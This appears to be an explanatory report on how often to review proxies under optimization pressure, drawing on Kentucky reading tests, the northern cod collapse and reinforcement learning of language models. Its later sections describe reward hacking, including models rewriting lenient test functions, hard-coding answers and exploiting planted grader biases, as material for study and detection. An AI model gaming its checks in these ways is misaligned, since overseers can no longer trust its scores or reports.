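# How Often to Review a Proxy That Is Being Optimized

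## What a proxy is and why the speed of review matters

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot easily measure. A school system that wants children to read well uses their marks on a reading test. A fishery agency that wants plenty of fish left in the sea tracks how much boats catch per hour. AI developers who want a model to give helpful answers train it against a score that predicts which answers people will prefer. Proxies tend to get worse with use, because anyone who gains from a high score has a reason to look for ways to raise it without improving the thing it stands for. Someone therefore has to compare the proxy with that thing from time to time. How often depends on how quickly the proxy gets worse and how long it takes to repair.

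### Target, proxy, optimizer, overseer

American school testing illustrates the four parts. The target is what the overseer actually wants, which here is children who can read. The proxy is the score on the state's annual test. The optimizer is whatever adapts to raise the proxy score, here the schools and teachers that the state holds accountable for it. The overseer is the person or body that can check and revise the proxy or restrain the optimizer, here the state education department. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes the same four parts in fields as distant as ecology and neuroscience, calling them goal, proxy, agent and regulator.

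In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose sharply between 1992 and 1994. Over the same period, the state's scores fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with much lower stakes. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were "bogus". A smaller gap has persisted. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that from 2009 to 2024, state tests overstated progress on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Some of that gap may arise because the tests differ in content and states differ in curriculum. Other possible causes are teaching to the test, concentrating on selected pupils, and cheating.

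NAEP is also only a proxy for reading, but schools have little reason to drill for it, so it can serve as a check on the faster and more detailed state test. In this report, a review means comparing a proxy with a check like this and then deciding whether to change anything.

The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Here "target" means the number people aim at, which is the proxy, not the target as just defined.) The law is an adage, not a theorem, and the amount of harm depends on the case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) identifies one harmful case, in which the mismatch between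 measure and goal is occasionally enormous.

Fixing a proxy once is rarely enough, because people can find flaws in the new version too. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats, and when the corpses piled up, they paid for tails instead. John and colleagues recount that tailless rats soon appeared in the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and that some residents had begun to farm rats.

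### Two sources of drift

Drift is the gradual loss of agreement between proxy and target. It has two sources, and an overseer who watches for only one can easily miss the other.

The first is exploitation, in which the optimizer finds flaws in the proxy. Part of this is statistical. A proxy can be written as the target plus an error, so picking the highest proxy scores tends to pick high values of both. If the target and the error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, a school that scores ten points above average is, on expectation, only five points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form and point out that it affects every inexact measure.

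Their extremal form is harder to plan a review schedule around. Strong optimization pushes the system into a region where nobody has observed the relationship between proxy and target, and where it may not hold. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, the change can come with little or no warning, and the breakdown may not show at all under weak optimization. So a long clean record under a weak optimizer is little evidence of what will happen under a strong one. A training algorithm exploits a flawed score without intending to cheat.

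The second source is a change in the world while the rule stays the same. Such a change can alter what a measure indicates even when nobody games it. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes a common failure in which a measure that used to be useful has lost its validity. For example, a state may rewrite its reading curriculum but keep the old test. Warmer water may move fish away from the usual grounds, so the same boats and nets catch less even though the stock is the same size.

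Exploitation and environmental change call for different checks because they have different causes. Exploitation grows with the optimizer's effort, such as training steps taken or new gear bought, and mostly stops when the optimizer stops. It is easiest to find among the highest scores and the most sudden gains. If one school in fifty has started drilling for the test, a random sample of a hundred schools will contain about two of them, while a list of the biggest recent improvers may contain many more. Environmental change happens over time and through outside events, whether or not anyone is optimizing. A random sample, measured the same way every time, is a better check for it, with an extra check after any known shock. Top scorers would be a poor sample because they always look somewhat worse on a second measure, for the regressional reason above.

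The remedy for exploitation is to close a loophole or restrain the optimizer, while a changed world requires refitting the proxy to new conditions. In practice the two problems occur together. NOAA Fisheries (2023), the US federal fisheries agency, groups "market dynamics and changing practices" as reasons catch rates may not reflect the number of fish.

### How a quota fishery works

A fish stock is a group of fish of one species that share an area and breed with each other. Nobody can count them directly, so scientists periodically estimate how many there are. Managers use this estimate, called a stock assessment, to set the quota. NOAA Fisheries' *Fish Stock Assessment 101 Series* lists three kinds of data used in the estimate. Catch data come from logbooks, dockside records and observers on boats. Abundance data come, ideally, from research vessels that sample hundreds of locations with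 the same methods each year. Biological data cover growth, reproduction and natural deaths.

NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit* describes how the United States turns an estimate of a fish stock into a catch limit. A regional council calculates the catch that corresponds to the maximum sustainable yield, the largest long-term average catch the stock can support under existing conditions. A scientific committee then recommends a lower figure to allow for uncertainty, and the council sets the annual limit at or below that figure. Some of the uncertainty comes from late catch reports and delays in updating assessments. Where several countries fish one stock, they must agree on a total allowable catch and divide it into national quotas, as Seafish's *Fish stock assessment and management* explains.

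Research surveys cost money, and fishing boats produce numbers anyway. Hence the appeal of catch per unit effort (CPUE), the number or weight of fish caught per hour or other unit of fishing. A boat that lands ten tonnes in twenty hours has a CPUE of half a tonne per hour. The simplest assessments treat it as proportional to the stock:

CPUE = q × N

where N is the number of fish and q, the catchability, is the share of the stock that one unit of fishing removes. The trouble lies in q. If half the fish disappear while better sonar doubles q, CPUE does not move. Fisheries scientists call the tendency of catch rates to stay high while the stock falls hyperstability. It can also arise without new equipment, when the remaining fish crowd together and the boats know where.

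In this system, the target is a stock that can keep supporting the catch, the proxy is catch per unit effort (CPUE), the optimizer is the fleet, and the overseer is the management agency. A skipper who buys sonar wants to catch fish at lower cost and doesn't have to care how it affects CPUE. Regular assessment does not guarantee a stock's safety, as the collapse of Canada's northern cod showed.

### How training against a reward model works

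Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic three-step recipe for a chatbot. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. In the last step, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step repeats many times, and no person needs to read the answers during the process.

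The target is answers that help people, the proxy is the reward model's score, the optimizer is the training algorithm, and the overseers are the developers. In coding and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with another proxy, a checking program such as a set of software tests.

Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which good answers tend to be long because they are informative. A reward model may then learn to reward length itself, and training yields longer answers that are no better. If the proxy is a set of software tests, a policy that can edit files may rewrite the tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that high scores go with real quality early in training. Strong optimization later moves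 the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, and the score becomes unreliable for those outputs. The onset of reward hacking is the training step at which it passes a stated threshold, for example half of sampled outputs.

Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, the more familiar failure in which a model memorizes its training examples. Testing on new examples exposes overfitting, but it doesn't expose reward hacking if the same reward model scores them, because the policy really has become better at getting high scores from that reward model. A review of the proxy therefore needs evidence from a source other than the proxy, as Kentucky needed NAEP.

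Developers usually add a brake. In the standard formula, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives along with the reason for it, training maximizes

reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the policy and average the difference between each answer's log probability under the policy and under the starting model. An answer that has become four times as likely contributes log 4, or about 1.4. If the two models behave identically, the divergence is zero. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from moving far enough to exploit flaws in the reward model, but it doesn't fix those flaws. KL divergence also measures how far optimization has gone, which a count of training steps does only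 roughly.

### Review interval, lag and response window

Whether a review comes soon enough depends on three lengths of time. The review interval, T, is the time or number of training steps between two checks of the proxy against the target. The lag, L, runs from gathering the data for a review to its correction taking effect, including analysis, argument, approval and implementation. The response window, W, runs from when exploitation becomes detectable to when its damage becomes unacceptable. All three must be measured in the same unit. If that unit is training steps, developers partly control the lag, because a week of investigation spans many steps if the run continues and none if they pause it.

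A timeline with invented figures shows how they fit together. In month 0 a state compares its reading test with NAEP and finds that the results agree. In month 1 schools begin to drill for the state test, heavily enough that a comparison would reveal it. The response window opens then, but the next comparison isn't due until NAEP is given again in month 24, when the lag begins. Analysts publish the discrepancy in month 33, officials debate it, and a revised test reaches classrooms in month 48, so L is 24 months. If the state can accept at most three years of distorted teaching, W is 36 months. The damage therefore becomes unacceptable in month 37, and the correction arrives eleven months late.

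A yearly comparison would have caught the drilling in month 12 and brought the new test in by month 36, just in time. Keeping the two-year interval and halving the lag would also have brought it in by month 36. Lowering the stakes of the state test might have lengthened the window, because schools would have had less reason to drill. If the lag alone had been 40 months, no interval would have been short enough.

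Constant review also causes problems. Reardon and colleagues estimate that the two-year changes NAEP records have a reliability of only 0.49, meaning that about half of the variation between states is real and the rest is noise. An overseer who reacts to every change will therefore often correct a proxy that was sound. Revising a proxy also breaks the record that later reviews depend on. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states brought in new tests, only 34 of 204 combinations of state, subject and grade kept a comparable scale. A new test may also invite new exploitation, since theories of score inflation predict the largest gaps in a testing programme's early years.

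The overseer therefore needs an interval short enough for a correction to take effect before the damage becomes unacceptable, and long enough to distinguish drift from noise at each review. They have to find that interval while the speed of exploitation, the lag and the window are all uncertain, and decide what to do when no such interval exists.

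## How the northern cod fishery collapsed under regular review

Northern cod, a stock of Atlantic cod off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland, once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Scientists assessed the stock at least once a year from 1978 onwards, but it still collapsed, and the Canadian government closed the commercial fishery in July 1992. More frequent reviews would probably have made little difference, because the assessments relied for years on the catch rates of fishing boats, which in some years made the stock look larger than it was. The assessments had other faults too, and fisheries scientists disagree about how much each fault contributed to the collapse.

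### Canada's quota rule

In the century before 1950, boats caught an average of about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year, according to *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990). Large European trawlers then arrived, and the catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 before falling to about 140,000 by 1978. Canada had extended its control of fishing to 200 nautical miles from the coast in 1977, cut the foreign fleets' share and set out to rebuild the stock.

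The plan depended on a fixed level of fishing mortality (F), the rate at which fishing kills fish. Managers adopted a reference rate called F0.1, which for northern cod was 0.2. If nothing else killed the fish, a year at that rate would remove 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent, of the stock. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, who carried out the assessments, write in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* that until 1983 managers based quotas on 80 per cent of F0.1 so that the stock could grow. Managers then believed that the spawning stock had reached its goal of 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes, and moved to the full rate. The quota rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 tonnes in 1984, and stayed there until 1988.

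A quota of this kind is roughly a chosen catch rate multiplied by the estimated stock. If scientists overestimate the stock by 50%, a fleet that keeps to its quota catches 50% more than the rule intends. Some boats also exceeded their quotas. In 1986 European Community countries reported catching about 100,000 tonnes just outside the Canadian zone, where the international fisheries organization had proposed about 36,000.

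### What the assessments measured

Each assessment was based mainly on cohort analysis, which reconstructs the past size of a stock from catches. Harris uses the cod born in 1982 as an example. Scientists add up how many of them boats caught at age three, at age four and so on until none are left, then add an allowance for natural deaths to get the number of young fish that first joined the stock. They would have the total for the 1982 fish by about 1995, too late to set the 1988 quota.

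To estimate how many fish were still alive, scientists had to calibrate the method against an index of abundance, and they had two. One came from a Canadian research vessel that surveyed the stock every autumn by trawling at randomly chosen stations. The other was the catch rate of offshore trawlers, calculated from their logbooks and adjusted for differences between vessels, seasons and areas. *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997) traced which data each assessment used.

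| Assessment | Data used to calibrate it |
|---|---|
| 1978–1979 | Offshore fishing effort |
| 1980–1983 | Trawler catch rates, with an attempt to use the survey in 1982 |
| 1984 | Catch rates and survey, averaged |
| 1985 | Catch rates from 1977 onwards only |
| 1986–1987 | Catch rates and survey, in separate calculations |
| 1988 | Both in one new model, with the survey given about seven times the weight |
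| January and May 1989 | Catch rates and survey, averaged; May reused January's calibration |
| 1990 to January 1992 | Both, with catch rates now split by the age of the fish |
| May and June 1992 | Survey only |

The catch-rate index more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but the survey always indicated a smaller stock than the catch rates did. Baird and colleagues recall that the assessors usually settled on a figure midway between the two and had no grounds for giving either one more weight. Murphy and Shelton, however, count only four years in which the assessors averaged the results. When two measures disagree in the same direction every year, at least one of them is probably biased, and averaging leaves half of that bias in the estimate.

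Part of the increase was real, because the stock did grow after the foreign fleets left. But Canadian trawlers were replacing those fleets, and Harris's panel calculated that the trawlers' efficiency rose sharply between 1980 and 1985. In the equation CPUE = q × N, catchability (q) had gone up, and the assessors attributed that part of the rise in CPUE to a larger number of fish (N).

### How the error came to light

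In 1986 the gap between the two measures narrowed because the survey found far more cod than in earlier years. The assessors had reason to believe the new figure because they suspected that the survey had undercounted cod in 1984 and 1985. The bottom water in those two years had been the coldest since the surveys began, and survey estimates of some lightly fished flatfish had also dropped. Their 1987 assessment put the stock of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. By 1990 they thought the true figure for 1986 had been about 60 per cent of their original estimate. Harris's panel suspected that a change in the survey's timing had produced the unusually high 1986 result.

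In autumn 1988, after two more years of data, the assessors concluded that they had been overestimating the stock, and a fuller set of data confirmed this in January 1989. The F0.1 rule now gave a quota of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, less than half the previous quota. The actual quota was 235,000 tonnes. The scientists expected a catch of that size to leave the stock about as large at the end of the year as at the start. The fisheries minister also appointed an independent panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University of Newfoundland.

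In its final report in February 1990, Harris's panel found that the fleet had been fishing at no less than double the intended rate since 1977, and estimated current fishing mortality at 0.45 or higher. The panel said scientists had been "lulled by false data signals" and were too confident in short and unreliable records. It also showed that estimates of fishing mortality depended heavily on which years of catch rates were included. Using the record from 1978 onwards gave an estimate of 0.34 for 1988. Starting in 1982 raised it to 0.48, and starting in 1985 raised it to 0.57. The fleet was still learning in the early years, so including them made its improvement look like growth in the stock.

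At public hearings, inshore fishermen told the panel that their catches had been falling for years. "We told them so, but they wouldn't listen" was a common complaint. The assessments counted inshore landings but had no inshore index to compare with the research survey and the offshore catch rates. The panel recommended an inshore index and other independent measures, along with outside review of the government's science.

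The review also recommended cutting fishing mortality at once to 0.30 or less, and later to 0.20. Yet even this critical review found no immediate threat to the stock's survival. The fishery closed less than two and a half years later, after another revision triggered the closure. Myers and Cadigan (1994) report in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* that the estimate of harvestable cod fell by 500,000 tonnes between 1991 and 1992. They estimate the spawning stock at 22,000 tonnes in 1992, down from 1.6 million tonnes thirty years earlier.

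### Why catch rates can stay high

A common way to represent hyperstability is to replace the assumption that catch rate is proportional to the stock with a power law:

CPUE = a × biomass^b

Here a is a constant that sets the scale. The catch rate falls in proportion to the stock if b is 1, and more slowly than the stock if b is between 0 and 1.

Suppose b is 0.5 and a stock of one million tonnes gives trawlers two tonnes an hour. The stock then shrinks to 250,000 tonnes. The catch rate is multiplied by 0.25^0.5, or one half, so the trawlers still catch one tonne an hour. An assessor who assumes that the catch rate is proportional to the stock will conclude that half the stock, or 500,000 tonnes, is left. If the rule allows a catch of 20 per cent of the estimated stock, the quota will be 100,000 tonnes, which is 40 per cent of the actual stock. Averaging this estimate with a perfectly accurate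 survey would still give a quota of 75,000 tonnes, or 30 per cent of the actual stock.

The error also grows as the stock shrinks. The ratio of the estimated stock to the true one is

(current biomass ÷ original biomass)^(b − 1)

When the stock is at a quarter of its original size, the estimate is twice the true figure. At 9 per cent, the estimate is more than three times the true figure, and the same rule sets a quota equal to two thirds of the remaining fish. The formula doesn't include the interval between assessments, so an assessor who repeats the calculation every year as the stock shrinks still overestimates it by a larger factor each time.

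### Where the cod went

Two sets of data show how this could happen at sea. Canada began putting observers on trawlers in 1980, and from 1987 they covered 90 to 100 per cent of the winter fishery. Research vessels searched for cod with echosounders each late spring and early summer from 1983 to 1994. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) combined the echosounder records with observer data from about 275,000 trawl hauls.

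George Rose and David Kulka had already reported in 1999 that catch rates rose as the stock declined. This is worse than the power law with b at 0.5, under which catch rates still fall when the stock does. Skippers in the right place had better fishing than before, which raised the index.

Rose and colleagues argue that the cod had moved south. In the early 1990s about 450,000 tonnes of cod appeared in the south, at four times the densities of the 1980s, while numbers in the north fell. The distribution changed even where nobody was fishing. Cod caught in the south also began to resemble northern fish, with more vertebrae than southern cod normally have and blood that could produce as much natural antifreeze as that of cod from colder water. Rose and colleagues attribute the move to a cold climate, changes in capelin (a small fish that cod eat) and the cumulative effects of fishing on cod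 behaviour. The move put the remaining cod within easy reach of Canadian and foreign trawlers.

Exploitation and environmental change acted together here, although they can be distinguished in theory. Colder water helped to concentrate the fish, the fleet followed them, and catchability rose without anyone trying to mislead the assessors.

### What caused the collapse

Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers made the best-known case that overfishing caused the collapse in 1994. Murphy and Shelton summarize the argument but disagree with it. Hutchings and Myers argued that reliance on commercial catch rates was one of two main causes of overexploitation between 1977 and 1991. They noted that estimates from commercial data showed the stock tripling between 1978 and 1988, while research surveys showed little change. They thought a power law fitted the catch rates better than a straight line, and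 Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire later gave its exponent as 0.4 to 0.5.

In 1996, Walters and Maguire drew three lessons from the collapse. Assessment errors can lead to overfishing through quotas that are too high or through overly optimistic long-term forecasts that encourage people to build too many boats. Using commercial catch rates as an index of stock size carries a major risk of overestimating the stock, so governments need to keep paying for surveys. And even a species that lays as many eggs as cod can be fished down until too few young fish replace the dead, so target harvest rates should be lower than managers have often assumed. They added that good information may cost so much that managers would do better to limit the catch directly, for example by closing large areas to fishing.

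Later work supported parts of the overfishing account. According to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* (Hutchings and Ferguson, 2000), catch rates reported by inshore fishermen fell by 40 per cent for traps and 75 per cent for gillnets between 1980 and 1991. In *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (2021), Schijns, Froese and colleagues fitted a simple population model to catches going back to 1508 and also blamed industrial trawling. According to Hakai Magazine's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?*, their model suggests that cautious management after the foreign fleets left could have sustained catches of about 200,000 tonnes a year.

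The main alternative explanation is that something other than fishing killed the cod. The winter of 1991 was unusually cold, and many of the fish scientists expected to find afterwards were missing. Myers and Cadigan tested this idea. The standard model treated the survey's errors as independent across ages, and under that assumption natural deaths appeared to have jumped in 1991. But a survey that overcounts one age usually overcounts the others too, because the same trawl and weather affect them all. When Myers and Cadigan allowed for this, the jump was no longer statistically significant. They found some sign of higher natural mortality from 1991 onwards when they added the 1993 data, but didn't trust the result. Either way, they estimated that the fishing mortality rate for older cod had passed 1 in both 1989 and 1990, which is enough alone to remove more than 60 per cent of those fish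 in a year.

The current official model, described in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), gives more weight to natural causes. It estimates that natural mortality rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. A rate of 2.5 would kill about 92 per cent of the fish in a year without fishing. Capelin collapsed in 1991, which may explain part of this rise. The model also estimates that fishing killed more cod than natural causes did for most of the 1950s to the 1980s. On these estimates, fishing wore the stock down and natural deaths contributed heavily to the final crash. Unreported catches can appear as natural deaths in a population model, though the 2026 model is designed to account for incomplete reporting.

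A few scientists rejected the mismanagement account altogether. Winters and Brattey (1998), in *Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod*, found that inshore trap catches, gillnet catches and tagging results were all consistent with a stable stock until about 1990. But the inshore evidence is less clear than either side suggests. Murphy and Shelton reanalysed the data that Hutchings and Myers had used and found that the decline in trap catch rates depended on the area and the method of averaging, but they confirmed the decline in gillnet catch rates off south-eastern Newfoundland.

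The most direct challenge to the story about catch rates is Shelton (2005), *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*. Shelton re-estimated the stock from survey data alone and compared the result with estimates that also used catch rates. He found that catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but saw no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. His earlier paper with Murphy shows that catch rates were roughly proportional to stock size from 1978 to 1988. From 1989, when trawlers were working dense groups of fish, catch rates were higher than that relationship predicted. Murphy and Shelton trace the worst overestimates to other sources. In the early 1980s, assessors combined the catch rates of the old foreign fleets and the new Canadian one into a single series. An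 anomalous survey in 1986 distorted the 1987 assessment. The errors of 1991 and 1992 came mostly from large numbers of young cod that appeared in the survey and then disappeared.

A corrupted proxy therefore does not fully explain the fishery's collapse. Still, Shelton accepts that catch rates inflated some of the estimates, and Murphy and Shelton accept that catch rates stayed high in the last years before the closure, when a warning would have mattered most. They also make a good case against a single power law. Catchability seems to have shifted first because one fleet replaced another and later because the fish crowded together. Such shifts are harder to correct for than a power law with a known b, because no fixed formula can correct for a change whose cause nobody has noticed yet.

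The survey's record shows that even an independent check can mislead. The survey was the better of the two measures, and the fleet could not influence it, but one bad year misled the assessors because they had so few other years to compare it with. More frequent reviews would not have helped, because the survey took place only once a year and an extra meeting between surveys, like the one in May 1989, gave the assessors little new data. Even after they found the error, the government set a quota 88 per cent above the one its own rule called for. That delay was political, and a better proxy would not have prevented it.

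### Herring and other cod stocks

Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) describe a herring fishery where catch rates also rose as the stock declined. As with cod, the assessment assumed that catch rates were proportional to the size of the stock, so it overestimated the stock when few fish were left. The problem is therefore not limited to cod, but these cases can't show how often catch rates mislead, since people studied them because the stocks had collapsed. Murphy and Shelton thought that trawler catch rates would still be worth collecting if the cod fishery reopened.

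Catch records, which cohort analysis depends on, can also be wrong. By 1993, six Canadian cod stocks had collapsed. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, compared two histories of each stock, one from surveys and one reconstructed from catches. The number of young fish declined from the early 1980s in the reconstructions, but not in the surveys. More young cod died where fishing was heavier. One explanation is that crews threw small fish overboard uncounted. If so, heavier fishing made the catch records less accurate when assessors most needed them.

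### The stock in 2026

Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, after a 32-year moratorium. The 2026 assessment estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes (95 per cent confidence interval: 423,000 to 696,000). It gives a 70 per cent probability that the stock is in what Canada calls the healthy zone, which it has reached for the first time since 1992. In June the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). The new quota is for one year only (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*, 2026).

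The conservation group Oceans North (2026) had asked the government to hold total catches at the previous year's 42,867 tonnes until the growth had lasted longer. The assessment projects a 36 per cent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if catches stay at that level, and a 44 per cent chance if they are 64,301 tonnes, the closest scenario to the new total. Oceans North also objects that nobody fully monitors the recreational catch, which may add thousands of tonnes a year.

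The model no longer uses commercial catch rates. It uses the research survey, a separate inshore survey, acoustic estimates, landings, tagging and data on capelin, but these sources have begun to disagree again. Catches have risen since 2020, so fishermen should be returning more of the tags that scientists attach to cod, but they aren't. Taken at face value, the tags imply lighter fishing than the survey and the reported catches do. The scientists left out the tagging data from 2020 onwards, which stopped the model from revising its past estimates every time new data came in. They call this an interim measure because they don't yet know the cause of the disagreement. It could be a change in how fishermen report tags or in how well the survey covers the stock.

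The standard for judging the stock's health has also fallen. Canada defines its health zones as fractions of the size of spawning stock that would give the maximum sustainable yield, and successive assessments have lowered the estimate of that size. As a result, according to the assessment, the stock's status has tended to improve more than its growth in biomass would justify.

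## Measure how fast the proxy is being exploited

Canada reviewed its cod quota every year, but for most of the 1980s nobody had a good estimate of how quickly the trawlers were getting better at finding fish. Without such an estimate, an overseer can only guess how often to review a proxy, because optimizers work at very different speeds. In one recent experiment with a language model, an exploit spread from 20 to 60 per cent of answers in 18 training steps. Fishing fleets, by most estimates, take 18 to 35 years to double their catching power.

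### Discovery and growth

Exploitation has two stages, starting with discovery, when the optimizer comes across a flaw and begins to use it regularly, followed by growth, when the exploit spreads. The stages need separate measurements because a flaw can go unused for 400 steps and then take over in 50. An average over the whole run would suggest a slow, steady rise, so an overseer who relied on it would check far too rarely once the exploit had appeared.

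Time to discovery is simply a number of steps, months or years. Growth needs a rate. Percentage points per step are a poor choice, because the share of outputs that use an exploit tends to follow an S-shaped curve. The odds are easier to work with. If p is the share, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and if they multiply by the same factor at every step, then

log odds at step t = log odds at step 0 + r × t

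The slope of a straight line fitted to the measured log odds approximates the growth rate r, and the odds double every 0.69 ÷ r steps. If the points bend away from the line, the growth rate is changing.

### An experiment with a planted bias

In ordinary training nobody can date the discovery exactly, because nobody has the true score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting the flaw themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, trains a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on open-ended tasks, and a larger model grades the answers against written criteria. Two judges see every answer:

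proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × b

The first judge gives the clean score. The second checks only for the planted feature, and b is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. Training rewards the sum of the clean score and b, but the researchers record the two separately.

They planted four biases, one at a time: for certain words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. They tested each on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction-following tasks) and HealthBench (medical questions). They defined the onset of hacking as the first step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers using the shortcut had each passed a threshold. Because any one choice of thresholds is arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs and used the most common result. Hacking occurred in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset.

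| Task and planted bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, wording | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, wording | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut then rose by "at least 40%" within 100 steps. The 40% is almost certainly in percentage points, since use in the HealthBench wording run rose from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 steps. The odds of use in that run grew sixfold, doubling about every seven steps. The exception was the format bias run, where use took 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent and the odds doubled about every 180 steps.

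Wang and colleagues plausibly explain the difference by suggesting that an exploit spreads slowly when it is hard for the model to carry out. When they asked Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern, it succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time with the other three biases but only 66 per cent of the time with the format. Any developer can run this test before training, with very little effort, for each exploit they can think of.

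The size of the bonus affected the time of discovery more than the speed of the rise that followed. In the HealthBench wording run, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. The rise from 20 to 60 per cent took 18 to 29 steps at every bonus size tested.

The odds ratio in the table is their proposed predictor of early discovery. It is the odds of finding the shortcut in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps. When the ratio is above 1, the shortcut is more common in successful answers, so training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers succeed. Within each task, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset.

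The predictor is less dependable than the table suggests. It is based on only six runs, and for the tone bias, 60 steps of data would have been available only eight steps before the onset. The paper also reports that the relationship holds when the bonus changes, but its figures don't support this. With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the VerInstruct format run had a higher ratio than the HealthBench wording run but reached its onset much later. The same reversal appears at the standard bonus if the ratio is calculated from the first 30 steps. It seems safer to use the ratio to rank possible exploits within one task than to forecast when an exploit will begin.

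No hacking appeared with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features are so rare in those tasks that the model would have needed much longer to find them. If so, the two runs show only that discovery takes longer than the training lasted. An overseer should record such a result as "later than the last step", because "never" would overstate what is known about the proxy's safety.

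### Predicting onset from the training recipe

CHERRL covers one run per setting, so it can't show how much onset varies by chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. In most runs, the prompt said a function called run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own lenient version. In the rest, the model could hard-code the answers to a few visible examples. *SimHack* sets the threshold for onset at half of the sampled outputs.

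How often a model hacks before training is only a rough guide to how soon it will reach that point. Deng and colleagues cite Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), which treats hacking as a matter of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards, as evidence that the initial rate carries some information. In their own runs, however, a model with a higher initial rate sometimes took much longer. Onset also differed between recipes (the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate) and between repeated runs of one recipe.

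The arithmetic of the training method helps to explain this. The algorithm reinforces each output according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the average for the same problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, and one hack earns full reward while the other 15 fail. The hack is then 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If seven honest solutions also earn full reward, the hack is only 1 standard deviation above. A rare hack on hard problems can therefore be reinforced more strongly than a common one on easy problems. Hacks also spread from one problem to another. Among the outputs that passed only the visible examples, ordinary wrong programs were common and clear hard-coding was rare at first, but hard-coding came to dominate.

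SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built, follows these dynamics without training the model. For each problem it keeps three probabilities: that an output is correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws a batch of outputs from these probabilities and updates them:

new probability ∝ m × old probability + s

The multiplier m strengthens or weakens behaviour that is already present, and s adds new behaviour, for instance when a hack on one problem makes hacks on others more likely. Both depend on the batch just drawn. With invented numbers, take a problem where 30 per cent of outputs are correct, 5 per cent are hacks and 65 per cent are neither. If m is 1.1, 1.5 and 0.9 for the three, and s is 0.01 for hacks and zero otherwise, the new figures are 33, 8.5 and 58.5 per cent. (The working version applies the update to log odds and adds some smoothing.)

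The researchers fitted m and s to ten runs of the small model and predicted onset for eight recipes on the larger model. Their predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3 per cent on average. Using five real runs of each recipe to forecast five others gave an error of 23.5 per cent. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. One of the eight recipes, which used a learning rate less than half the usual one, makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Its error is exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the researchers recorded the final step as the onset for such runs. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9 per cent.

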